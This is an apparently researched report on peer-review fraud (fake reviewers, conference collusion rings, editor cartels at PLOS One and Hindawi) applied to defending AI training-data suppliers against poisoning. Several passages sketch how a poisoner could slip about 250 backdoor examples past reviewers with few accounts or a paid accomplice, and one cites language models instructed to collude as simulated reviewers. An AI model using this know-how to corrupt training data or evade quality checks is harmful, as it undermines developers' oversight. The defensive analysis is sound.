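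Stigbrand's *Retraction Note to multiple articles in Tumor Biology* (2017), signed by the journal's editor, lists papers from 2012 to 2016, so the fraud had gone on for about four years. Springer saw no strong pattern in the authors' affiliations. That would be expected if a service sold the reviews, since its customers need not have known each other. A data supplier that looks for collusion only among colleagues and classmates would miss an arrangement like this.

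China's science ministry investigated the authors, nearly all of whom were Chinese. It found 486 of them at fault "to some degree" in a scheme to nominate fictitious or paid reviewers, as Grant reported in *Peer-Review Fraud Scheme Uncovered in China*. That is four to five people per paper, so the total probably includes many co-authors who played a small part. Penalties included suspended projects, cancelled grants and lost promotions.

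Springer found 12 compromised papers at a second journal, *Molecular Neurobiology*, during the same inquiry, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer purge fake reviews takes 10 neuroscience papers* (2017). *Tumor Biology* had moved to SAGE by then, but Web of Science, an index that universities and funders use to judge journals, stopped covering it in July 2017.

### Clues that a careful poisoner would not leave

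The impostors at both journals were caught because they overdid the fraud. Chen's ring needed many accounts because it wanted to publish many papers, and the accounts investigators found led them to others. Hyung-In Moon, a researcher in South Korea, was exposed because his reviewers often answered within 24 hours. When an editor confronted him in 2012, Moon readily admitted that he had written many of the reviews himself, and several journals retracted 28 of his papers.

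A poisoner could stop much sooner. A contributor who wrote 20 examples a day would reach 250 in under three weeks, at a pace that nobody would find odd. A second account to approve the work might be enough if the supplier happened to send it the poisoned examples. The supplier could still compare the wording and timing of reviews, as SAGE did, but it would have far less to compare with two accounts than with 130. It also should not count on a tip-off like the one Nayfeh received, since contributors to a secretive project may have little idea what is normal.

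### How many impostors the searches missed

The 94 false profiles can't be turned into a rate because Shah and colleagues don't say how many genuine profiles the staff examined or how they chose which profiles to examine. Retraction Watch describes a pool of "thousands". Based on experience with AI conferences, Shah told the site that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake.

Shah's estimate that one profile in 200 is false is hard to check against the 94 false profiles the staff found, because the size of the pool is given only as "thousands". At that rate, a pool of 18,800 would contain exactly 94 false profiles, and the staff would have missed none. A pool of 50,000 would contain 250, and they would have missed 156. A pool of 5,000 would contain only 25, and they had already found almost four times that many. The estimate is an informed guess, and a supplier shouldn't apply it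 to its own workforce, where both the checks and the rewards for cheating are different. Shah and colleagues also knew of no similar investigation on any other platform to compare it with.

The retractions at *Tumor Biology* give a better idea of how much a search can miss. Springer retracted 64 papers from ten journals in 2015, including *Tumor Biology*, and 25 more from *Tumor Biology* in 2016. The first two rounds therefore caught at most 89 of that journal's papers. The third caught 107, so the earlier rounds had found fewer than half of the bad papers known by April 2017. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first inquiry, which could not have caught papers published later, but most of the 107 are dated 2015 or earlier. Springer ran these inquiries knowing it had a problem and with every reviewer's name on file, yet it admitted that the extent "was not obvious from the earlier investigations".

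### Linking an account to a real expert

Data suppliers have one advantage over conferences. Shah and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to demand verified proof of identity from reviewers online, but Mercor already requires such proof. An impostor there would need a convincing document in the victim's name. Even then, the document doesn't connect the person to the credential. If it shows that an applicant is named Maria Lopez, and a medical register lists a licensed Maria Lopez, somebody still has to establish that they are the same woman. A check at admission also doesn't help if the account holder later sells or lends the login, as some AI trainers have done.

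For researchers, Shah and colleagues suggest linking the account to past publications by checking that the applicant uses the same email address or account that submitted them. The platform could also ask applicants to log in through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number, and compare that number with those on the papers. An ORCID number alone is weak evidence of identity, because the registry doesn't verify who registers or prevent duplicates.

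A supplier could make this check in minutes for a scientist who publishes regularly. Most practising doctors and lawyers have published little or nothing, so requiring papers would exclude the people whose everyday experience the supplier is paying for. The supplier could instead write to them at an address from a licensing register or an employer's directory, rather than the one in the application. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) describes a case in which an editor looked up the addresses of two suggested reviewers instead of using the ones the author had provided. One reviewer's reply led to the discovery that the author had given another journal bogus accounts.

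This check probably gives a supplier more for its money than any other, because it tests exactly what the 94 impostors got away with. It delays an honest expert by a few days and takes away some privacy, since not everyone wants an employer to learn about a second job. The supplier could instead call a phone number listed on a professional register. Conferences also benefit from public profiles, because researchers can come across a false profile in their own name. A supplier's list of experts is private, so a doctor whose name somebody has stolen will not find out unless the supplier writes to them.

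### Duplicates, vouching and new accounts

Removing duplicate accounts would burden honest experts the least. A supplier that holds identity documents can check whether one person appears under two names, and can also compare payment details. Shah and colleagues also mention internet addresses and browser fingerprints (the settings that make a computer recognisable). Two doctors at one hospital may well share an internet address, so the supplier should ask about a match before banning anyone. But a supplier can search only its own accounts, and many experts work for several suppliers. Searching across companies would require sharing identity data, which experts would have good reason to resist.

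Vouching is harder to get right. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, used to accept a university email address as sufficient for a first submission. In response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, it has required since January 2026 that an established author in the same field endorse each newcomer (Jones, 2026). Shah and colleagues recommend vouching only if the consequences of misconduct spread through the network, so that people who vouch for an impostor risk their own standing.

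Mercor's referral payments are nearly the opposite, since they reward people for bringing in colleagues. A supplier could withhold the payment until the recruit had passed every identity check, and re-examine a referrer's other recruits if one turned out to have a false identity. But requiring every applicant to have someone vouch for them would shut out experts with few contacts, such as recent immigrants and people in solo practice. It would also fill projects with friends of friends, which makes collusion easier. Vouching is more useful as an alternative for people who can't pass another check, provided that nobody reviews the work of someone they recommended.

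Shah and colleagues also advise organisers to look closely at profiles that appear shortly before a deadline. At a data supplier this would flag nearly everyone, because projects are short and recruit quickly. It would work better to limit how many examples a new account can add before a fuller check. With a limit of 50, an attacker would need five accounts instead of one to add 250 poisoned examples. The limit would also reduce what honest newcomers earn at first, and a project may last only a few weeks, so the supplier would have to do the fuller check promptly.

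An identity check would also have to avoid focusing on the wrong people. According to OpenReview's current instructions, *Signing up for OpenReview*, an email address at a recognised institution allows immediate activation, while a public one such as Gmail can mean a wait of up to two weeks. Most of that delay falls on independent and retired researchers, and an impostor with a university email alias may avoid it.

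### Staff accounts and identity records

These checks on experts don't protect the accounts of staff who assign the work. In 2012 somebody gained access to an editor's account at *Optics & Laser Technology*, an Elsevier journal, and sent papers to fake reviewers. The journal retracted 11 papers, though their authors were not implicated and could resubmit. Someone with access to a project manager's account at a data supplier could send training examples to fake reviewers in the same way, and the records would show the manager as the person responsible. Stronger login checks for managers would not inconvenience honest experts. Some conferences also assign reviewers partly at random, which reduces an impostor's chance of getting a particular paper. Suppliers could do this cheaply wherever they have enough qualified reviewers.

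Collecting more proof of identity increases the harm a leak can do. After someone widely shared the names of authors and reviewers at ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, others used the names to harass people or propose collusion. ICLR banned the person who spread the names and rejected papers by authors and reviewers who tried to collude. A supplier that stores passports and face videos would have more to leak, and a leaked list of who reviews which project would help a poisoner find an accomplice.

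In *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, STM, the trade association for academic publishers, recommends identity checks proportionate to the risk, with alternatives for legitimate researchers who can't pass the usual ones. For a supplier of training data, that would mean stricter checks on people who approve work than on those who only write it, since one reviewer with a false identity can let through examples from many contributors.

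## Collusion rings among genuine reviewers in computer science

Genuine experts can pass every identity check and still agree to approve each other's work. In computer science, a collusion ring is a group of reviewers who secretly favour one another's papers while appearing independent.

### How friends reach one another's papers

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, drew attention to collusion rings in a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM. Careers in the field depend on a few large conferences, which accept only 15% to 25% of papers. A conference of this kind has about 5,000 reviewers, many of whom are also authors. One conference received 10,000 papers in a year, up from 1,000 six years earlier.

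Organisers can't match that many papers to reviewers by hand, so they use software. Reviewers read titles and abstracts and bid on the papers they would like to review. They also declare conflicts of interest, which rule out papers they could not judge impartially. The software then measures text similarity, meaning how closely each submission resembles a reviewer's past papers, and combines it with the bids into a score. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, use a formula based on one from NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference:

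score = ½ × text similarity × 2^b

Here b is 1 if the reviewer bid on the paper and 0 otherwise, so a bid doubles the score. The software picks the assignment with the highest total score that stays within everyone's workload limit and avoids the declared conflicts.

Friends can get assigned to review one another's papers quite easily. Conferences hide authors' names, but an author can tell a friend the title. The friend then bids to review the paper and doesn't declare the conflict. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues simulated a dishonest bidder in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), using data from ICLR 2018 with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. The reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding strategically. Even the hundredth-ranked reviewer got the paper more than a quarter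 of the time by bidding this way.

### The ring Littman described

The members of Littman's ring told one another the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They wrote very positive reviews of those they were assigned, and may have lobbied meta-reviewers. They occasionally threatened honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some temporarily changed their names on the conference system during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers. The threats and lobbying make sense because a paper usually has at least three reviewers, and the others can outvote a single ring member.

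Littman did not name the conference. He relied on its program chairs, who had spent "countless hours" on their analysis, and wrote that he had no reason to doubt them. His account is credible but secondhand, and outsiders can't check it. He later told Times Higher Education that many more researchers had contacted him about similar behaviour, and that some alleged collusion in the review of US research grants. Nobody knows how common rings are. In a discussion published by AIhub (2025), one speaker called them the biggest bad-practice problem in publishing but added, "I haven't seen any of the evidence".

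Ordinary disagreement among reviewers helps hide a ring. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, one rejected almost 60% of those the other had accepted. An undeserved acceptance is therefore not suspicious on its own.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *CABAL* that during reviewing for AAAI-27, a large AI conference, organisers found evidence suggesting that reviewers had coordinated their bids outside the platform. AAAI announced audits, threatened bans of several years and, as in 2021, barred pairs of reviewers from judging each other's papers. That rule does not cover a ring of three in which each member reviews the next one's paper.

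### What investigators established about computer architecture

The best-documented case comes from computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. In 2019 Huixiang Chen, a University of Florida student with a paper at that year's International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), died by suicide. Rumours spread of bullying and of improper influence on the review process. Littman wrote that a junior researcher in the field "may have" taken his own life rather than continue in a "possible" collusion ring.

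The first two inquiries found nothing. Staff at ACM, the computing society that sponsored the conference jointly with the engineering society IEEE, could not substantiate the rumours. In parallel, a joint committee of the two societies interviewed reviewers and reported "no evidence of misconduct" in the review of the paper, according to Falsafi and Torrellas, in *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*. Two of its four members had been leading members of the committee that chose the conference's papers, though none had reviewed this one, according to SIGARCH's *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*. (SIGARCH is ACM's computer-architecture group.)

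In January 2020 an anonymous blogger published confidential details of submissions and reviews, and a witness emerged whom the committee had not interviewed. ACM then hired lawyers and forensic specialists. They spent more than 800 hours interviewing about 20 people, having hundreds of messages translated and examining several devices.

ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. They had also colluded to support a submission by asking other people to draft messages for the conference's review system. An author had coerced a co-author who repeatedly doubted a submission's results into going ahead with it. The investigators also found breaches of reviewer confidentiality at two other architecture conferences, HPCA 2019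 and ASPLOS 2017. Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing with ACM or reviewing for it.

These findings do not establish that there was a ring whose members traded reviews. ACM described collusion over one submission and did not mention bidding. It named nobody and did not refer to Chen's death. The investigators saw signs of other wrongdoing but could not link it to particular people.

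Other claims remain allegations. In *ACM SIGARCH follow-up statement about violations of code of ethics*, Falsafi mentions reports from other conferences of people privately asking for support for a paper under review. Jecmen and colleagues quote a 2020 blog post in which T. N. Vijaykumar says that investigators in another ACM community found reviewers and authors bidding on and pushing for each other's papers. SIGARCH's leaders took the allegations seriously, but rejected claims that all conference organisers were complicit in large-scale collusion.

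This history should worry a data supplier. Two inquiries, one with access to the reviewers, missed collusion that a third inquiry confirmed after a leak. Much of the evidence was in private messages and on personal devices, which a supplier would normally have no right to search. At least some of the collusion happened after reviewers were assigned, so a better way of assigning them would not have prevented it.

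Some of the reforms apply to that later stage. HotCRP, a system that many conferences use to manage reviews, began logging every download. Grot, Jiménez and colleagues (2021), in *SIGARCH/TCCA Best Practices for Conference Reviewing Process*, tell organisers to hide reviewers' names from one another for as long as possible and to block reviewers from papers they have no reason to read. A supplier could adopt both rules with little inconvenience to honest experts.

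### Capping the chance of any one match

Organisers rarely know which bids are dishonest. The method that Jecmen and colleagues proposed in 2020 therefore limits the probability of every match, honest or not. Let S(r, p) be the score of reviewer r for paper p, and F(r, p) the probability that r gets p. The software chooses the probabilities to

maximise Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), summed over all reviewers and papers,

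subject to three conditions:

- Σₚ F(r, p) ≤ k for each reviewer, so that nobody gets more than k papers;
- Σᵣ F(r, p) = ℓ for each paper, so that every paper gets ℓ reviewers;
- 0 ≤ F(r, p) ≤ Q(r, p) for each pair, where Q is the cap.

The organisers can use one cap for everybody or set a lower one for people who have worked together. The software then draws an assignment at random. It repeatedly picks a loop of undecided pairs and shifts probability around it until at least one pair reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of each shift at random, weighted so every pair keeps its intended probability overall.

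Suppose three reviewers must each take one of three papers. One reviewer, Ben, has a friend who wrote paper 1, and Ben's bid doubles his score for that paper from 0.45 to 0.90.

| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.90 (0.45 without the bid) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cara | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Without the bid, the best assignment gives paper 1 to Ann, paper 2 to Ben and paper 3 to Cara, for a total of 1.80. With it, the best total is 2.20, and Ben is certain to get his friend's paper. Under a cap of 0.5, the best solution amounts to a coin toss. On heads, Ben gets paper 1, Ann paper 2 and Cara paper 3; on tails, Ann gets paper 1, Cara paper 2 and Ben paper 3. Ben's chance of getting his friend's paper falls to one half, and the average total falls to 1.75, about 80% of the maximum.

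The loss is large here because a pool of three people has few good substitutes. On the ICLR 2018 data, a cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the maximum total score. The score measures how well the reviewers' expertise matches the papers, which is only a rough guide to the quality of their reviews.

Conferences have accepted a poorer fit between reviewers and papers in exchange for randomness. AAAI capped the probability of each assignment at 0.52 in 2022, when it assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023). A newer algorithm in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) gives more randomness for the same fit.

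The cap works against one dishonest reviewer but less well against a group. If four friends all bid on a paper and each has a 50% chance of getting it, they will fill two of its three places on average. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general, but it is easy to bar two reviewers from the same group, such as one university, from sharing a paper. When the researchers divided the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15, this rule did not reduce the quality of the assignment any further. However, organisers have to know the groups in advance, and members of a ring have every reason to hide their connection.

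### Searching the bids for rings

Random assignment limits what a ring can do but doesn't identify its members. In a 2024 paper, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether bids could identify them. They drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on at least one of the second's papers. A group's density is the share of possible arrows between its members that exist. Ten reviewers have 90 possible arrows, so a density of 0.8 means 72 of them exist.

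One dataset held real bids from AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, by 596 reviewers on 526 papers. The other, S2ORC, had synthetic bids by 2,483 reviewers on 2,446 real papers. The team assumed all these bids were honest and then added rings of various sizes and densities, running 50 trials for each combination.

They tried several established algorithms. The simplest, which looks for the group with the most arrows per member, consistently returned far too many people. Another favours groups that have more than a third of the possible arrows. TellTail, which had detected fraudulent followers on Twitter, compares each group with what random rewiring of the arrows would produce. They ran Fraudar, which was designed to find fake product reviews, on a second version of the data that linked reviewers directly to papers.

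The algorithms reliably found only large, dense rings. On the AAMAS data, none detected rings of up to 20 members with a density of up to 0.8 when using a graph of directed links between reviewers. With a graph that included papers, Fraudar and one other algorithm did very well when a ring had at least 20 members who placed at least 80% of the possible bids on one another's papers, but both missed rings of 14 members who placed every possible bid. Results on S2ORC with this second type of graph were significantly worse.

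For a ring of 10 reviewers who bid on all of each other's papers, the group identified by the best detection algorithm overlapped with the true ring by an average of 31%. (Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either.) Undetected rings got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers in the AAMAS data and up to 24% in S2ORC.

Rings are hard to detect partly because honest specialists also bid on one another's papers, since they work on the same subject. But that does not explain all the failures. In the AAMAS data, there was no honest group of 8 to 12 people in which every member had bid on every other member's work, yet the algorithms still missed rings that fit this pattern. The algorithms were not given the size of the ring, and they could score a larger, looser group of honest reviewers as more suspicious.

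These experiments used only bids and authorship, so they don't rule out detection with richer data. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) uses review scores instead. One of its tests deletes a suspected group's reviews and counts how many of the group's own papers drop out of the accepted set. It then repeats the deletion with random groups of the same size to see whether the drop is unusual. The team reports high sensitivity, but on collusion it had added to the data. The comparison could also flag honest colleagues who share a subject and a taste in papers, because they too differ from a random group.

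Zhou and colleagues simulated a conference with language models as reviewers and told some of them to collude in rings of two or three. Collusive bidding more than doubled the rate at which ring members were assigned their target papers, and ring members scored those papers about two points out of ten higher than honest reviewers did. Shared expertise again made the rings hard to distinguish from honest groups. Checking only the strongest bids identified colluders accurately but found few of them. Because the models were following instructions, the size of these effects is weak evidence about human reviewers.

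### Manipulated text matching

Some venues, including CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, have dropped bidding and so depend more on text similarity. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluders can manipulate text similarity too, which organisers had generally assumed was safe. Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their past papers the software considers, and authors can word an abstract to resemble a friend's work.

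The team tested this on data from NeurIPS 2023, with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers. They began with reviewers who ranked 101st in similarity to a paper, too low to have a realistic chance of being assigned it. When a person edited the abstract, the reviewer reached the top five in 92% of 25 trials. With automatic editing, even reviewers who started at 1,001st did so in 67% of trials. When the abstract was left unchanged, the reviewer's choice of past papers was enough in 41% of trials. A place in the top five does not guarantee the assignment, but most papers have three to six reviewers.

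Honest readers offered little protection against altered abstracts. The team asked 58 researchers to skim papers with altered or merely paraphrased abstracts. The researchers judged about 24% of the altered abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrased ones, but none suspected manipulation.

Requiring reviewers to list ten past papers cut the success rate to 19%, according to the team's shorter report, *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. Using the average similarity across a reviewer's papers, instead of the highest, reduced it from 49% to 32% when reviewers could not choose their papers. Both measures may match reviewers who have changed fields with the wrong submissions. Hsieh and colleagues also recommend some random assignment, which works regardless of the colluders' method. The conference platform has since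 added safeguards based on their findings.

### Contributors and quality reviewers from one pool

A data supplier that draws contributors and quality reviewers from the same pool is vulnerable to collusion in much the same way as a conference whose authors also review papers, especially if the supplier recruits through referrals.

Suppliers have an advantage over conferences in how they assign work. A task queue usually gives reviewers the next item instead of a list of titles to bid on, so they have less control over whose work they get. That advantage shrinks if reviewers can skip items until a friend's appears, or if they can choose their own specialities, much as conference reviewers choose which of their past papers to list. A supplier can base specialities on verified licences and send skipped items to someone chosen at random.

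One accomplice can approve many more poisoned examples when the pool of qualified reviewers is small. Suppose a contributor submits 250 poisoned examples, each goes to one randomly chosen reviewer, and one reviewer is an accomplice. With 100 reviewers, the accomplice can expect to see two or three of the examples. With five, as there might be in a rare specialty, the accomplice can expect to see 50, about as many as it took to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments on Llama. Honest reviewers may also pass some of the rest.

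In other ways a supplier is more vulnerable than a conference. An accomplice at a conference has to persuade a paper's other reviewers, but if a supplier uses only one quality reviewer, that reviewer's approval is final. A conference ring also tends to leave a pattern of mutual favours, because its members all want their own papers accepted. A poisoner could instead pay a reviewer who contributes no examples, and a search for reciprocal approvals would then find nothing.

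Experts can also easily contact each other in private group chats, where a contributor could find out who reviews a project without using the supplier's platform. The supplier can't see these conversations, and being in a chat is poor evidence of wrongdoing, since most people probably join to compare pay or ask for help with confusing instructions. Banning the chats would punish honest experts and lead dishonest ones to hide their contact.

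A more practical step is to widen the ban on reviewing people one has recommended to cover other known ties, such as a shared employer. The results on ICLR data suggest that such a rule has little downside in a large pool. In a small specialty, it might leave no eligible reviewers, and the supplier would have to pay for one from outside.

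## Journal editors who passed fraudulent papers at PLOS One and Hindawi

A journal editor can accept a paper alone, unlike a conference reviewer, who has one vote among several. PLOS One, which publishes research from across the sciences, relies on thousands of working researchers who volunteer as editors. They choose a paper's reviewers, read the reports and make the decision, and staff help only as much as the editors ask them to. These editors have more power than a quality reviewer at a data supplier, who doesn't usually pick the other people who check the work.

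An editor's power to accept papers is valuable to paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications. Agents for some mills have reportedly tried to bribe editors. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for editors who had accepted more bad papers than chance would explain.

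### The 45 editors at PLOS One

The team collected the 276,956 articles that PLOS One had published by November 2023. By March 2024 the journal had retracted 702 of them, about one in 400. The team also treated comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems with published papers, as a warning sign, and 2,241 articles had at least one. Every article names the editor who handled it, so the team could count how many articles with either warning sign each of 18,329 editors had accepted.

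The 45 flagged editors made up 0.25% of PLOS One's editors. They handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. The journal retracted 212 of the roughly 3,600 articles they handled, a rate of about 6%, compared with less than 0.2% for articles handled by other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS One retracted.

The arithmetic is correct, but the team listed the 45 editors for different reasons. Some had accepted too many papers that the journal later retracted, and some had accepted too many that drew PubPeer comments. Others were listed because their own submissions kept going to flagged editors. Because the team used retractions to select some of the editors, part of the 30.2% follows from the selection method. PLOS One had not retracted about 94% of the papers these editors accepted. Many of those are presumably sound, but some may never have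 been rechecked.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues, in *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*, a conference abstract, set the 45 beside 53 editors at ten journals from another publisher, Hindawi. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 53 counts only editors with too many retractions. These are the like-for-like figures from the full study:

| Reason for flagging | PLOS One | Ten Hindawi journals |
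|---|---|---|
| Too many retracted papers | 22 editors | 53 editors |
| Too many papers with PubPeer comments | 33 | 52 |
| Too many papers accepted within 30 days | 88 | 96 |

The team picked those ten journals because they had the most retracted and commented-on papers, so the journals are not typical even of Hindawi. Speed was a poor sign of collusion at PLOS One, which had once encouraged its editors to work fast.

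### How the test works

A disproportion test measures whether one person handled more bad items than chance would explain. Retraction rates at PLOS One varied from year to year, so each article gets a chance of retraction that depends on when it came out. If the journal published 20,000 articles in one year and later retracted 60, every article from that year has a chance of 0.3%. Adding up the chances for all n articles that an editor accepted gives the number of retractions to expect:

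expected retractions = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose the journal actually retracted k of them. The probability of k or more by luck alone is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) )

The sum covers every set of at least k of the editor's articles. Within each term, i runs over the articles in the set and j over the rest, so the term is the chance that the journal retracts exactly those articles and no others. The number of retractions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses where each coin has its own bias. The test is one-sided, so only an excess of retractions counts.

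With 18,329 editors, some honest ones will look suspicious. A result that luck produces once in a thousand tries would turn up for about 18 of them. The team therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the editors' probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with

limit = 0.05 × r / 18,329

The method flags everyone up to the last rank that falls below its limit, which is about 0.00006 at rank 22. On average, luck should account for no more than about 5% of the people flagged, or roughly one of the 22 editors flagged for retractions.

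Richardson and colleagues chose not to publish any names, according to amarallab's *systematic_fraud*, their code page. Reporters at Nature then combined the same public records and named five editors who together handled about 15% of PLOS One's retracted papers. Shahid Farooq, a botanist at Harran University in Turkey, handled the most of these, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system*. He handled 79 articles between 2019 and 2023, and the journal retracted 52 of them.

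At the journal's average retraction rate of 0.25%, an editor who handled 79 articles should expect 0.2 retractions. The chance of 52 or more is about 1 in 10¹¹⁴. The rates in those particular years may have differed from the average, but even if they were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 1 in 10⁶². At the average rate, four retractions would have been enough to flag him.

### Why a high score is not proof of intent

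A score like that rules out luck but not every innocent explanation, because the formula treats retractions as independent events, and journals now issue most of them in batches of more than ten. An honest editor who specialised in a subject that a paper mill had targeted might accept a dozen of the mill's papers and see them all retracted on the same day.

Retraction rates also vary widely by subject. In a separate comparison of fields within RNA biology, Richardson and colleagues found that the rate was about 0.1% for work on CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing method, but peaked at around 4% for work on long non-coding RNAs. An honest editor who handled 79 papers from a field with a 4% rate would have a 39% chance of seeing four or more retracted, which would look suspicious compared with the journal's average. The team tried to account for differences between fields, but only cell biology had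 enough retractions for a meaningful test, and their conclusions held there.

The retractions are not fully independent evidence either. PLOS One retracted many of these papers because of undisclosed ties between authors and editors, without claiming that their findings were false. When a journal retracts papers because it suspects the editor who accepted them, its suspicion raises that editor's score.

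Farooq told Nature that he had relied on the reviewers' reports and lacked the tools to detect conflicts of interest. Another of the five, Zhihan Lv, had published his own work in a special issue he was editing for a different journal. He said he had not realised at the time that this was a conflict. Richardson told Science that some editors might be taking bribes, but that colleagues might also be making informal arrangements. Retraction counts can't distinguish these possibilities. A data supplier that ran such a test would have good reason to recheck a high scorer's earlier work, but not to accuse anyone or withhold pay on the score alone.

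### Editors who handled one another's papers

The records of who handled whose papers are harder to explain innocently. The team mapped the flagged people at PLOS One, drawing an arrow from each author to the editors who had handled that author's papers. The map showed a dense cluster of editors at institutions in four countries who had served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS One later retracted more than half of the papers they accepted, with nearly identical notices. According to Nature's report, as quoted in the blog post *Bad apples identified*, the cluster included 19 people.

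PLOS One lets authors recommend an editor, and a specialist might well recommend someone familiar. That could explain a few of the arrows, but hardly a closed circle at a journal with thousands of editors. The team also found 21 authors whose papers went to flagged editors suspiciously often. The real number is probably higher, because the team could identify only 8.8% of the journal's authors unambiguously.

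The wording of those notices comes from an investigation PLOS One began itself. In March 2022, one of its editors noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 manuscripts in ten months, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022). The journal's ethics team looked at who had written and handled the related papers. Within a month, its list grew from 50 submissions to more than 300, about 100 of them already published.

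Authors often asked for a particular editor without disclosing that they worked at the same institution or had recently published together. The editors then invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties to the authors. One editor, whom authors requested for a quarter of the submissions, handled more than 30. About three-quarters of the editors involved had joined the board since 2020, when the submissions began to arrive. That timing would fit a group that joined to approve its own members' work, though PLOS One said it did not know exactly what had happened.

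The investigators found no plagiarised text or duplicated images, the usual marks of a paper mill. Renee Hoch, who managed the team, said that in any one or two articles "the issue might not seem as severe". A data supplier would likewise need to check both its training examples and who had approved them.

The submissions listed more than 1,700 authors. About three-quarters of them appeared only once, and Hoch thought these were probably not mainly responsible. Three corresponding authors disputed the retractions, and two of them denied any relationship with the editor who had handled their papers.

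### What the test needed

Someone had noticed the group more than three years before the disproportion test was published. In a statement that Knowledgespeak summarised, PLOS said it had removed the editors and retracted the affected articles before the study came out. The test was still useful because it showed outsiders how much of the journal's trouble came from a few people. But it relied on retractions that PLOS One had issued after its own investigations, so it could not have replaced those investigations.

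Outsiders could run the test because PLOS One prints the handling editor's name on every article and lets anyone download all of them. According to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*, Hoch pointed out that the researchers had picked PLOS partly for this openness, and that the same problems affected journals across the industry. Most journals can't be tested this way, and one that withholds its editors' names may look cleaner only because outsiders can't check it. Hindawi's articles were also available in bulk when the team did its work, but Wiley, which owns Hindawi, no longer offers them publicly.

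A data supplier doesn't need public names, because its own records can show who approved each example. But it has nothing like a retraction. Scientists keep reading old papers and sometimes find faults in them, but few people look at a training example again after the model has been trained on it. The test also depends on volume, and Farooq's 79 articles took several years to accumulate, whereas a training-data project may last only weeks.

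### How long the bad papers stayed up

Retractions often come years late. Zhihan Lv handled 54 articles for PLOS One between 2017 and 2021. The journal removed him from its board in 2022 and has retracted 43 of the articles, 31 of them only in 2025, three to eight years after he handled them. When Richardson and colleagues downloaded their data in March 2024, at most 12 of the 43 had been retracted. That was still more than enough to flag him, but a more cautious editor might have escaped detection.

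Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026), in *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, examined 748 retractions that cited a conflict of interest, most of which also cited concerns about peer review. The median time from publication to retraction was 948 days, or about 2.6 years. AI developers replace their models much faster. A warning that took as long would arrive after many people had used the affected model, though it could still matter if the developer had reused the dataset.

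Some of the delay occurs before anyone complains, but journals are also slow to act on complaints. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how journals responded when researchers reported 891 suspect papers. About three-quarters of the journals had reached no conclusion on any of their papers. At three journals that had decided some cases, the median time to a decision ranged from 22 to 34 months.

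PLOS One has become better at stopping fraudulent papers before publication. Hoch and Chenette, in *Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards*, report that the journal detected 50 large cases between 2021 and 2024, involving more than 7,000 submissions and publications. In 2022, 530 of the papers in these cases had already been published, and the journal caught only about 41% of the total in time. By 2024 that share had risen to about 90%. Hoch and Chenette both work for PLOS, and their figures cover only fraud that the journal has detected, so more papers from 2024 may yet turn out to be fraudulent. Even so, the improvement is large, and it came from screening submissions, authors and editors early instead of waiting for retractions.

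### Mass retractions at Hindawi

The problem was much bigger at Hindawi, which announced in September 2022 that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals after finding networks of reviewers and editors who had manipulated peer review. Its investigators had noticed identical text in different reviews, reviews that arrived extremely quickly, and a few people who reviewed a great deal, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). Some of those involved had also misused the databases that publishers use to vet reviewers.

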